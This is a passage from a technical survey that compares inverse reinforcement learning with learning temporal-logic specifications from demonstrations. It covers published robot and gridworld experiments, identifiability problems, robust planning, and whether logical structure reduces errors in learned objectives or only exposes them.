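| Move a surgical tool to a needle | over 99% | 5 | 100 |
| Place a cube | 96% | 5 | 16 |
| Open a door | 100% | 5 | 16 |

The IRL figures appear to come from other researchers' papers, not from new runs. For the cube and the door, the figure of 16 is the top of a range, since the IRL method used between 4 and 16 demonstrations. It could open the door with 4, although its learning was less stable. That is one fewer than the method with formulas used.

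The robot also trained for 10 million steps on the cube task and 5 million on the door task, with a reward that depended on the formulas throughout. The comparison doesn't include a run with the formulas but without demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much the five demonstrations contributed. In the cube task, the robot lifted the cube when the target was in the air and pushed it when the target was on the table. Both behaviours satisfy a formula that specifies only the cube's final position. If the demonstrator had wanted to avoid scratching the table, someone would have had to add that requirement to the formula.

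In both studies, a person supplies the formulas as side information (facts about the task) in addition to the demonstrations. The results are a good reason to write down what one already knows about the task, but they are not evidence that a formula inferred from demonstrations would outperform an inferred reward.

### Learning the order of a task

Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do learn the logical part. Their agent is an aerial vehicle flying over a simulated landscape of buildings, trees, barrels and stones. For instance, a region counts as a building region if more than six of its nine cells are buildings. In the hardest of three tasks, the vehicle must visit buildings, trees, barrels, stones and then buildings again, and any other order is a failure.

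The program learns an automaton by testing sequences of regions. It generates a sequence, the demonstrator tries to fly it, and the environment reports whether this completed the task. If it did, the demonstrator adds several demonstrations of the sequence. L*, a standard algorithm for learning automata from yes-or-no answers, then builds a candidate automaton. The program combines this automaton with the MDP and fits a neural-network reward to the product by maximum-entropy IRL. If the resulting policy succeeds too rarely, the program searches for a sequence that the automaton misclassifies and starts another round.

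One intermediate automaton accepted the correct order but also let the vehicle leave, come back and start again, which the real task does not allow. The program corrected this in a later round, and it found the right automaton for all three tasks within three rounds.

There were two baselines, both of them deep maximum-entropy IRL. One had no memory. The other had four bits, which recorded whether the vehicle had visited each type of region. Memarian and colleagues trained every method in one landscape and tested it in ten new ones, with these average success rates:

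| Task | IRL with learned automaton | IRL with four bits | IRL without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 93% | 0.2% |
| 2 | above 89% | 89% | 2% |
| 3 (buildings twice) | 96% | 11% | 0.3% |

The winning method is itself a form of IRL, so the experiment compares kinds of memory, not rewards with formulas. On the first task, four hand-made bits of memory raised the success rate from almost zero to 93%, and the learned automaton added only two percentage points. Topper and colleagues later cited the figures for memoryless IRL.

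For the third task, Memarian and colleagues blame the repeated region, because a bit that is already 1 can't record another visit. This is only part of the explanation. As the vehicle follows the correct order, the bits read 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111, so they do determine which region comes next. But they don't change when the vehicle fails by straying back over a region it has already visited, or when it finishes the task. A counter for completed stages and a flag for failure would fix both problems. The automaton records only these two things here, so its real advantage is that nobody had to design it.

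The methods also learned from different data. The automaton-based method could choose its queries and learned from failed sequences as well as successful ones. Memarian and colleagues do not state how many demonstrations each method received.

### The same learner with and without a formula

The closest thing to an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest, is in Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*. Their learner sees only part of the current state. It fits reward weights to ten demonstrations by maximum causal entropy, and the experimenters can add a temporal logic formula $\varphi$ as a constraint:

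$$\Pr(\text{the robot's trace satisfies } \varphi) \ge \lambda.$$

The experiments tested the learner with and without the formula, and with and without memory. They also varied whether the expert could see the full state or only part of it.

In the main example, a robot must leave a maze of 14 cells and can only see the walls next to it, so six corridor cells look identical. The reward has three features: time, reaching the exit and entering one of two bad cells. The formula requires the robot to always avoid the bad cells, and the learner must satisfy it with a probability of at least 0.9. An expert who can see everything behaves in ways the robot can't copy. This table shows how much reward the robot lost when it learned from such an expert instead of one with a partial view.

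| | No memory | Ten memory states |
|---|---|---|
| Without the formula | 57% | 18% |
| With the formula | almost none | almost none |

Memory alone therefore removed about two-thirds of the loss, and the formula removed nearly all of it. The formula added a limit on how often the robot may enter the bad cells, but no new vocabulary, since the reward already had a feature for those cells. As with the lava, ten demonstrations may not show how large the penalty should be, and the limit makes up for this.

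Temporal logic may not have been necessary for that. The formula "always avoid the bad cells" only limits the chance of entering two cells, and a designer could impose the same limit without a formula. Djeumou and colleagues did not test a version that did so.

The benefit varied a lot across the other tasks. In one, the robot has to intercept a player before the player escapes, and the formula made no difference. Djeumou and colleagues explain that the reward features could already express everything in the formula. In another, the robot must get to an exit without being seen by two guards on unknown routes. Without the formula, it learned to stand still until a guard came near, incurring a penalty at each step. When it was required to satisfy the formula "stay undetected until you reach the exit" with probability 0.98, it learned an optimal policy. The reward had features for the exit and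 for detection in this task too, but the learner could not work out from ten demonstrations how much the exit mattered without the formula.

Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, added a larger test, in which a robot vehicle drives through a simulated village with 3,350 states. An expert steered it to a waypoint ten times. The experimenters set the true reward at 50 for arriving and −30 for gravel, yet the expert often drove over gravel. The formula required "no gravel until the goal" with a probability of 0.9. The robot avoided the gravel only when it was given the formula. They report a 294% difference in reward, but their wording leaves it unclear what the percentage is of.

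In this test the formula corrects the demonstrations and the score rewards that correction, so a learner that faithfully copied the expert's tolerance for gravel would score badly. The formula also shows how easily specialists misread temporal logic. Djeumou and colleagues write that the formula doesn't necessarily force the robot to reach the goal. Under their own definitions it does, because of the same feature of "until" that many of Greenman and colleagues' students misunderstood.

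This ablation is much cleaner than the earlier comparisons because the features, demonstrations and memory stay fixed while the formula is added or removed. But people wrote the formula, and it was correct. An inferred formula might have been wrong, and the constraint would then have pushed the robot towards the mistake.

### Inferred formulas against inferred rewards

Cho and colleagues published a test of inferred formulas in 2025. Their method, ILCL, is given the task reward, for example how close the robot is to its goal, and must learn a rule that the demonstrators obeyed along the way. Its genetic algorithm searches for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many as possible of the robot's earlier traces violate. The robot then practises under that formula, and the search repeats. If the robot takes a shortcut through a blue region that no demonstrator used, the next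 formula is likely to forbid the shortcut. The robot's attempts serve the same purpose as random behaviour in the 2017 specification score.

The experiments used four simulated tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of traces that satisfied an example of a learned formula but broke the true rule. It therefore measures errors in the formula, separately from failures to obey it.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Violations |
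|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | always avoid red, and avoid blue until green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Navigation 2 | visit red, then green, then blue | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | press on the surface between two points and nowhere else | 100 | 0% |
| Peg in a shallow hole | keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at the right stages | 100 | 11.2% |

The learned formula for the second navigation task is a good example of a rule that looks right and has a gap in it. Leaving out the exact distances, it is

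$$(F\,\text{blue}\ U\ \text{green})\ U\ \text{red}.$$

If the robot starts away from the red region, this more or less enforces the correct order. If it starts on red, the outer "until" is true immediately, so the robot doesn't have to visit green or blue. Small errors in the distances can also cause violations.

Cho and colleagues compared ILCL with five other methods. Three learn numerical constraints on individual states and actions. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, extend adversarial imitation and adversarial IRL so that the robot can divide a task into stages. All the methods received the same features related to the true rule, such as the distance to the nearest red region. Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL also received features to help them learn the reward.

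ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task in the training environments. Its highest rate there was 32.5%, on the first navigation task. Hier-AIRL broke the rule in only 21% of the wiping runs, but earned little reward.

The transfer tests were harder. The navigation area was 1.5 times as wide, the surfaces to wipe were wavy, and the holes were tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10. Every baseline broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except Hier-AIRL on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. ILCL again did best on each task, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on the peg task. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to a strict measure, under which one bad time step counts as a violation, and partly to their training method, which lets the robot trade some violations for reward.

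In their test on a real arm, they tilted the holes to −25, 60 and 90 degrees. The arm inserted the peg at each angle, after up to four hours of further training per hole. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

These results are stronger evidence for learned formulas than the earlier studies, because nobody wrote the rule in advance and all the methods had the same demonstrations. They still don't show whether the advantage comes from the logic or from memory. Cho and colleagues gave the numerical methods no record of whether the robot had reached green, and on the simplest of Memarian and colleagues' tasks, a few bits of such memory accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The two imitation methods can represent stages, but they also had to learn the task reward, which ILCL already had.

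### Comparisons between logic learners

Some papers call their problem inverse reinforcement learning and then compare only logic learners. Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues (2023), in *LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the formula that best explains a set of traces. They want every part of the formula to earn its place. "Always $p$ or $q$" should score well on a trace that alternates between $p$ and $q$, and badly on one where only $p$ ever happens. (The scoring rule in the paper doesn't achieve this. At each step exactly one of the two is true in either trace, so both traces get the same score.)

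The data came from random 10-by-10 grids. For each true formula, an agent choosing at random among the actions the formula allowed produced 1,000 acceptable traces, and 1,000 unacceptable ones were added. Each trace had 100 to 150 steps. Each learned formula was judged by how much less often its best policy satisfied the true formula than the ideal policy did.

| Method | Average error | Size of input |
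|---|---|---|
| Constraint optimisation (theirs) | 0.031 | 1,000 |
| Ranking of candidate formulas (theirs) | 0.037 | 200,000 |
| Traces2LTL (the rival) | 0.112 | 1,000 |

The optimisation method's error was less than a third of the competing method's on an input of the same size. The ranking method needed 200 times as much input for a similar result, but it could process that much, while the other two methods timed out.

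These results don't show how well a reward learner would do, because Afzal and colleagues did not run one. A standard IRL method would have had trouble with their data, since an agent that moves at random within the rules has no goal to infer, and IRL cannot use traces labeled only as unacceptable. The data suit a formula learner, much as Puranic and colleagues' formulas suited their own method.

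Logic papers often do not compare their methods with a reward learner. Kasenberg and Scheutz expected IRL to be faster but did not run it, and the 2026 work still lacks this comparison. Watanabe and colleagues did not run IRL on their new grids, and *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* compares one formula solver with others. Roy and Huang use questions in place of demonstrations, which makes a comparison with ordinary IRL even harder.

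### What the baselines had to work with

The table shows how equal the conditions were in each experiment. Djeumou et al. kept them closest to equal, but people supplied the formulas. Memarian et al. and Cho et al. inferred the logical part, but their baselines had less memory or a harder problem to solve. None of these experiments compares an inferred formula with an inferred reward using the same propositions, memory and data.

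| Study and baseline | Source of the logic | Same propositions? | Same memory? | Same data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puranic and colleagues, 2021: causal entropy IRL | people | no, only the formulas identify obstacles and goals | no, for tasks with two goals | no, 10–800 optimal demonstrations against 2–5, some of them bad |
| Puranic and colleagues, 2023: published IRL results | people | no | unclear | no, the figures come from separate experiments |
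| Memarian and colleagues: IRL without memory | learned from questions | no, it sees objects but gets no region labels | no | no, it cannot ask questions |
| Memarian and colleagues: IRL with four bits | learned from questions | yes | partly | no, it cannot ask questions |
| Djeumou and colleagues: the same learner without the formula | people | yes, as reward features | yes | yes, apart from the formula |
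| Cho and colleagues: numerical constraint learners | learned from demonstrations | yes, as features | no | yes |
| Cho and colleagues: imitation in stages | learned from demonstrations | yes, plus reward features | partly, they learn their own stages | same demonstrations, but they must also learn the reward |
| Afzal and colleagues: another formula learner | learned from good and bad traces | yes | yes | yes for the 0.031 result, no for the 0.037 one |

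## Whether logical structure reduces errors or only exposes them

No published experiment varies the logic while holding everything else fixed, but we can still ask how a formula would affect each of the ways a learned objective goes wrong. The recharge task has examples of four of these ways.

| Source of the error | Example with a reward | Example with a formula | Do more demonstrations in the same place help? |
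|---|---|---|---|
| The learner cannot express the true objective | The state does not record whether the robot is wet | The vocabulary lacks "brown" | no |
| The learner has the wrong model of the demonstrator | The demonstrator is more impatient than the learner assumes | The learner mistakes impatience for a deadline | no |
| Several objectives lead to the same behaviour | Shaping | Brown tiles surround all the water, so nobody can break the drying rule | no |
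| The demonstrations never exercise a requirement | No demonstrator has to choose between lava and a long detour | Nobody gets wet | yes, if they are varied |

Logical structure may reduce errors by ruling out wrong objectives, only make errors visible, or move errors into the vocabulary and grammar. Each of these competing claims holds for part of the table.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

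Skalse and Abate treat a demonstrator model as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns a policy. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, observing behaviour cannot distinguish the two rewards. If the demonstrator follows a different function $g$, a learner that assumes $f$ observes $g(R)$, where $R$ is the true reward, and looks for an $R'$ with $f(R') = g(R)$. The mistake is harmless if $R'$ is always equivalent to $R$ for the purpose at hand. Any reward that produces the right behaviour is enough for copying a skill, but not for learning what a person values.

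Their analysis covers demonstrators who act optimally, Boltzmann demonstrators and maximum causal entropy. For the Boltzmann model, a short calculation shows one thing it tolerates. Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ exactly and may give any reward to any state and action. It can then set

$$Q'(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ln \pi(a\mid s), \qquad R'(s,a) = Q'(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q'(s',b)\big].$$

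The second equation is the Bellman optimality equation solved for the reward. So $Q'$ is the optimal value function for $R'$, and applying the Boltzmann model to $Q'$ gives exactly the observed policy. In each state, the action with the highest $Q'$ is the one the demonstrator chose most often, so optimizing $R'$ gives the right action wherever that choice is a best one.

The amount of noise the learner assumes doesn't change which action it infers to be better. If the demonstrator picks the better of two actions 60% of the time, a learner with $\alpha = 1$ infers an advantage of 0.41 and a learner with $\alpha = 3$ infers 0.14, but both identify the same action as better.

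Mistakes about the discount factor or the wind are harder to notice, because a robot that plans in the same place with the same wrong assumption recovers $Q'$ and behaves correctly. Suppose a small charger worth 1 is one step away and a large one worth 2 is three steps away. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.6 goes to the small one, since $0.6$ is more than $2 \times 0.6^3 \approx 0.43$. A learner that assumes 0.9 infers that the large charger is worth at most $0.9/0.9^3 \approx 1.23$, and might estimate 1.1. If somebody then moved the large charger one step closer, the demonstrator would switch to it but the robot would not.

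A formula has no discount factor, so it can't contain this mistake, but impatience can still mislead a formula learner. If every demonstration ends in a recharge within six steps and the grammar allows deadlines, "recharge within six steps" fits as well as "eventually recharge" and is tighter, so it ranks higher under the 2017 score. On a larger grid, the robot may be unable to meet that deadline. Logic has moved the error into the deadline, where it is easier to notice, because a reader can see the six and ask where it came from, while few people would think to question the 1.1.

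A wrong model of the wind affects how formulas rank through $q$, the chance that random actions satisfy a given formula. If two formulas fit the same demonstrations, this error can reverse their order only if neither implies the other.

Logic can also make a learner more sensitive to lapses. Suppose five of ten demonstrations of the recharge task go through the water, and the demonstrator forgets to dry off in one of those five. If the wet robot always makes its choice on the same tile, it heads for brown in four cases out of five. A reward learner whose state records wetness still infers that drying off is better. For the formula learner, using the illustrative figures from the discussion of vocabulary, random actions have a 6% chance of satisfying the task with the drying rule and a 10% chance without it.

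| | Task with the drying rule | Task without it |
|---|---|---|
| No lapses | 1,650 billion | 10 billion |
| One lapse in ten | 4.1 billion | 10 billion |

A single lapse by the demonstrator is enough to make the formula learner drop the rule. This happens because the learner scores whole traces, not because it uses logic, and a formula learner that scored single actions might do better. If the demonstrator forgot the rule most of the time, the reward learner would also get it wrong.

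People depart from the standard models in more systematic ways too. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically and care about risk, which the usual models don't allow for. They also cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models produced large errors in the inferred reward and less wrong models produced smaller ones. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a mistake about which options the demonstrator had can be catastrophic. On the recharge grid, if a fence kept the demonstrator out of the water and the learner's map doesn't show it, a reward learner may give blue a negative weight and a formula learner may return "never touch blue". Anyone who knew about the fence could correct either result.

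Learning the demonstrator model and the objective together does not easily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that prefers simpler combinations of the two will always have degenerate solutions available. The 2017 specification score has a small version of this problem in the tie between a formula and its negation.

### Objectives that behaviour cannot separate

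Even with the right model, demonstrations cannot fully determine a reward, because shaping can change the reward without changing the behavior. A formula avoids this ambiguity because it gives one value to a whole trace and has no stepwise rewards to shape. Under the maximum-entropy model in a deterministic environment, each satisfying trace is $e^\lambda$ times as probable as each violating one, or about 148 times when $\lambda = 5$. An observer with unlimited demonstrations could therefore sort every possible trace into two groups by frequency and know the specification exactly.

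Logic removes an ambiguity in this setting, but the result has limited practical use because even twenty steps allow more than a trillion action sequences. It also depends on a demonstrator who is as likely to take a long route as a direct one. Real demonstrators mostly take short routes, so a trace may be missing because it is unacceptable or only because it is slow.

Another ambiguity affects both formulas and rewards. Earlier analyses of IRL tended to let the reward depend only on the state or on the state and action, but Skalse and Abate also let it depend on the next state. Suppose that when a robot steps onto a ledge, the wind blows it into a puddle on the left or one on the right with equal probability, and the episode ends. A reward of 1 for only the left puddle makes the step worth 0.5, and so does a reward of 1 for only the right. Likewise, the formulas "end in the left puddle"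 and "end in the right puddle" are each satisfied half the time. The demonstrator therefore behaves the same way whichever puddle they want the robot to reach.

Most methods respond to such ambiguity by picking one of the candidates and planning as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no idea how badly the plan might turn out. They start from the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$, which contains every reward that fits the evidence, and from the application, meaning what somebody intends to do with the result. For planning in a new environment, the loss $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$ is how far plan $x$ falls short of the best plan if $r$ is the true reward. They then choose the plan whose worst case is least bad:

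$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x).$$

They call this minimum the uninformativeness of the evidence for that application. On the original lava grid it is zero, because the safe route is best whatever the penalty for lava. Once the nearby yellow tile is gone, the penalty matters. The losses below use the earlier illustrative numbers and assume the designer allows any penalty from 0 to 20.

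| Plan | Loss if the penalty is 0 | Loss if the penalty is 20 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross the lava | 0 | 7.61 | 7.61 |
| Always take the safe route | 1.91 | 0 | 1.91 |
| Cross the lava one time in five | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.53 |

The robust plan is the last one. Raising the designer's limit to 100 lowers the share of runs through lava to about 4%, but no finite limit brings it to zero, and the demonstrations say nothing about where the limit should be. The method does what it sets out to do, which is to hedge between a demonstrator who doesn't mind lava and one who minds it a lot. Few owners of a robot would want it to hedge in this way. (Lazzati and Metelli's own algorithm solves a different application, comparing two policies, and they tested it only in a proof-of-concept experiment.)

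The same rule works on a set of candidate formulas if the loss is the shortfall in the probability of success. Suppose the candidates are "reach yellow" and "reach yellow and avoid red". The safe route satisfies both, so its worst-case loss is zero and the robot never has to touch lava. This is perhaps the clearest case of logical structure reducing an error. It works because the candidates include no trade-off between touching lava and saving time. If the demonstrator did make that trade-off, leaving it out would be a mistake.

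The Boolean version can go wrong when candidates conflict. Suppose a river separates the robot from the only charger, and the candidates are "never touch blue" and the drying rule, each combined with the requirement to recharge. Under "never touch blue", every plan fails, so no plan is worse than another. Under the drying rule, crossing and then drying off succeeds. The robust choice is therefore to wade in, which destroys the robot if the demonstrators stayed dry because water is fatal to it.

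Lazzati and Metelli point out that the most robust reward may not belong to the feasible set. When the candidates are formulas, the most robust choice may not even be a formula. If one candidate accepts a trace (1) and another rejects it (0), the value with the smallest worst-case error is one half, which a formula that only accepts or rejects cannot assign.

### Success and failure that look alike

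Reward machines have an identifiability problem of their own, about memory. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, worked out how much of a machine one can recover from behaviour when the labels are known but the rewards and memory states are not. The demonstrator acts on the current state $s$ and memory state $u$. An observer cannot see $u$, so Shehab and colleagues describe the behaviour by the sequence of labels so far, $\sigma$:

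$$\pi_{\text{PTP}}(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi\big(a \mid s,\, u(\sigma)\big),$$

where $u(\sigma)$ is the memory state that the machine reaches after $\sigma$. They call the left side a prefix tree policy. In the recharge task it would list what the robot does on tile $x$ after "blue", after "blue, brown", and so on.

Two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy in the given environment, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. The program looks for the smallest machine that meets the constraints from pairs of histories, and ordinary IRL then fills in the rewards. If the program is given the tree to a depth of $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, the same bound as in the 2026 method, it returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

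The search for memory states uses neither the transition probabilities nor the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. It assumes only that the demonstrator's behaviour depends on the current state and a finite memory of the labels. A wrong discount factor or wind model can therefore distort the rewards but not the memory, so splitting the objective into these two parts does reduce one kind of error. But if the demonstrator slows down after a third lap out of boredom, the search will add memory states to represent the boredom, even though it isn't part of the objective.

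In the patrol task, the guarantee calls for a depth of 256, but at a depth of 6 only six machines remained, all of them the true machine with its memory states renamed. The method works well here because the robot heads for a different room in each memory state. An optional assumption, that repeating a label makes no difference, reduced the constraints from 168,341 to 7,264. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, the program needed a depth of 9, because the robot had to pass through the hallway to reach each new room.

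Their block-stacking task ends differently. Three coloured blocks can stand in three piles in 60 ways, and the robot should build one particular configuration and then another, after which it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If it passes through a forbidden configuration on the way, it receives 0.2 and then nothing more. The true machine has four memory states: start, halfway, success and failure.

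With a depth of 8 and at most three memory states, the program found a smaller machine that also fits. It fits because the demonstrator acts completely at random after both success and failure, since its actions can no longer change its reward. No pair of histories therefore requires separate states for success and failure. Both must be separate from "start" and "halfway", where the behaviour is different, so with three states available, success and failure must share one.

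The smaller machine can still reproduce the behaviour. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100, so the machine could give a reward of 100 on reaching the second configuration, 0.2 on reaching the forbidden one, and nothing afterwards. This works as a reward but is useless as a specification, because an automaton that accepts or rejects according to its final state would have to accept both success and failure or reject both.

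When the program could use four memory states, it found more than 1,000 machines that fit. Shehab and colleagues conclude that recovering a unique machine of the true size requires longer histories. But they also say that the demonstrator behaves identically in the success and failure states, so histories of any length can't distinguish the two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only equivalence in behaviour. Separating the states would require other evidence, such as a person's judgment of which of two finished traces is acceptable, or a version of the task in which the demonstrator tidies up after a failure.

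A handful of demonstrations gives only a rough estimate of the prefix tree policy. To avoid mistaking chance for a difference in behaviour, the program tests each pair of histories. If a state came up $n_1$ times after one history and $n_2$ times after the other, it computes

$$\delta_j = \big(2^{|A|} - 2\big)\, e^{-n_j \varepsilon^2/2}, \qquad j = 1, 2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is half the total difference between the observed action frequencies. It treats the histories as different only if $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ is below a limit that the user sets.

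Suppose there are four actions and the limit is 5%. If the dry robot on tile $x$ heads for yellow nine times in ten and the wet robot heads for brown nine times in ten, the program needs 20 visits to $x$ after each history. If the preferences are only six in ten, it needs 317 visits, which a learner with five demonstrations would not have. Since the program runs many such tests, some will produce false differences, so it looks for a machine that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible rather than requiring all of them.

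*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version of this work, also applies the method to a robot arm and to data from experiments with mice. These applications go well beyond gridworlds, but a mouse's true reward machine is unknown, so the mouse data can show only that a machine fits.

### Does structure rule out enough?

The argument that structure reduces error depends on the size of the hypothesis class. Suppose someone draws $m$ traces at random and labels each as acceptable or not. A formula that misclassifies at least 10% of such traces agrees with all $m$ labels with probability at most $0.9^m$. With $N$ candidate formulas, the probability that at least one this bad agrees with all the labels is therefore at most $N \times 0.9^m$. The table shows how many labelled traces bring that probability below 5%.

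| Hypothesis class | Candidates | Labelled traces |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 grammar | 930 | 94 |
| Automata with four states and four labels | 69 billion | 266 |
| Automata with four states and a separate label for each of 16 cells | about $5 \times 10^{39}$ | 897 |

The small grammar needs about a tenth as many traces as the largest class, which is a substantial saving.

If the true rule is not in the class, enough labelled traces will eliminate every candidate, so the designer at least finds out. But *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) points out that learning from demonstration typically provides only positive examples. The learner must then rely on its preference for tight formulas, which goes wrong when no demonstration includes getting wet. Logical structure alone does not help with that row of the table.

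Restricting the class of rewards has the same effect. A designer could allow only rewards in which the penalty for lava is at least 6.9. The robot in the simplified lava example would then never cross the lava. Logic makes this kind of restriction easy to write, but a designer can also easily write the wrong one.

### Does the error move into the vocabulary?

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* observes that earlier work on reward machines ignored uncertainty about the vocabulary. Guarantees often depend on the labels being correct. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) proves that an agent learning by trial and error converges to the true machine and an optimal policy under two sufficient conditions. The first is that the agent's estimate of the labelling function matches the true function after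 finitely many episodes. The second is a minimum episode length, which is 655,359 steps for 16 cells and a four-state machine. Neither condition is necessary, but a proof that relies on the labels becoming correct gives little assurance about a robot whose labels stay wrong.

A learner that works out its own labels can avoid errors caused by a missing label, but the rule it learns may then fail in a new environment. In their 2026 method, Shehab and colleagues note that a program never needs more labels than there are cells, since it can give every cell its own. With these labels, the rule learned on the recharge grid might be "after cell 12, visit cell 30 before cell 51", which is correct only until somebody moves the tiles. The class of possible machines is also far larger than any in the table above.

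Moving an error can still be useful if people can find it in its new place. To check the labelling function on an 8-by-8 grid, a person compares 64 tiles with four colours, which takes 256 yes-or-no judgements and no knowledge of logic. If the labels are correct, any remaining fault must be in the rule or in the list of colours. A neural-network reward computed from a picture does not separate the labels from the rule, so when the robot recharges while wet, its designers cannot easily tell whether the network failed to recognise brown or gave it too little reward.

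### The clause that is not there

A reader sees only what a formula contains, and this is the strongest objection to the claim that logic makes errors visible. Suppose the learner returns "reach yellow and never touch red". Both requirements are correct and the formula is short, but it leaves out the requirement about drying. People already struggle to find the bad behaviour that a written specification allows, and here they would have to think of water without being reminded of it.

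A reward table can actually do better in this respect. If the state records wetness, the table has an entry for reaching yellow while wet, and a reader who sees the same 10 there as for a dry robot may wonder whether that is right. The formula has no entry to wonder about. (A neural network doesn't have one either, and a linear reward that lacks the relevant feature is no more help than the formula.)

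Defenders of logic can reply that people need not judge the winning formula in isolation. If the learner keeps its other candidates, software can find a trace on which they disagree and ask a person whether it is acceptable. Anyone who knows the task can answer a question such as "May the robot touch water and then recharge without drying off?" If each answer halves the number of candidates, ten answers reduce 1,000 to one or two. For block stacking, a person who rejects a trace through the forbidden configuration supplies the information missing from the behaviour.

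The software can also look for gaps in the winning formula, "reach yellow and never touch red", which omits "blue" and "brown" even though both are in the vocabulary. Four propositions give only twenty simple questions to ask: four like "must the robot avoid this?", four like "must it visit this?" and twelve like "must it do this before that?". None of them states the drying rule exactly, but a person asked whether brown must come before yellow would probably say "only if it got wet".

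This reply fails if the missing clause needs a word outside the learner's vocabulary, such as "brown". But a person's answers may still reveal that something is wrong. Someone who sees two recordings of the robot crossing water and then recharging, going by way of a brown tile only in the first, will accept the first and reject the second, although the label sequences are identical. Every formula over this vocabulary classifies both recordings the same way, so if both answers are right, no such formula can be correct.

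That proves misspecification and is a much clearer signal than the low confidence that Bobu and colleagues look for in a reward learner. The proof requires recordings, though, because a person shown only the labels sees "blue, then yellow" twice and cannot give different answers. A learner also discards the evidence if it treats the contradiction as the teacher's mistake.

So the objection holds against a single formula that somebody reads and approves, but it is weaker against a system that keeps its candidate formulas and asks people about actual behaviour. A system could do much the same with candidate rewards by showing people the routes on which the rewards differ. But logic makes the search for differences between candidates exact, and on small tasks the search takes little compute.

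### Small errors and total ones

Errors in rewards come in sizes. If a learned reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, it misjudges the total for any plan by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The plan that looks best therefore falls short of the true best by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the robot loses at most 2 in total discounted reward, so a learned reward can be slightly wrong everywhere and still produce a robot that does nearly as well as possible.

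A formula has no comparable margin, because a verdict is either right or wrong. In the illustrative figures, leaving out the drying rule changes the verdict on only 4% of random episodes, those in which the robot recharges wet. But if the shortest way to the charger leads through water, the robot may recharge wet every time, and the formula would then misjudge every episode the robot produces.

The bound for rewards is reassuring only if the demonstrator's own preferences are a matter of degree. On the altered lava grid, suppose the true penalty is 4.1 and the learned one is 4.0. The robot crosses the lava and loses 0.04 units of reward, well within the bound. But if the demonstrator meant that the robot must never touch lava, it breaks that rule on every run.
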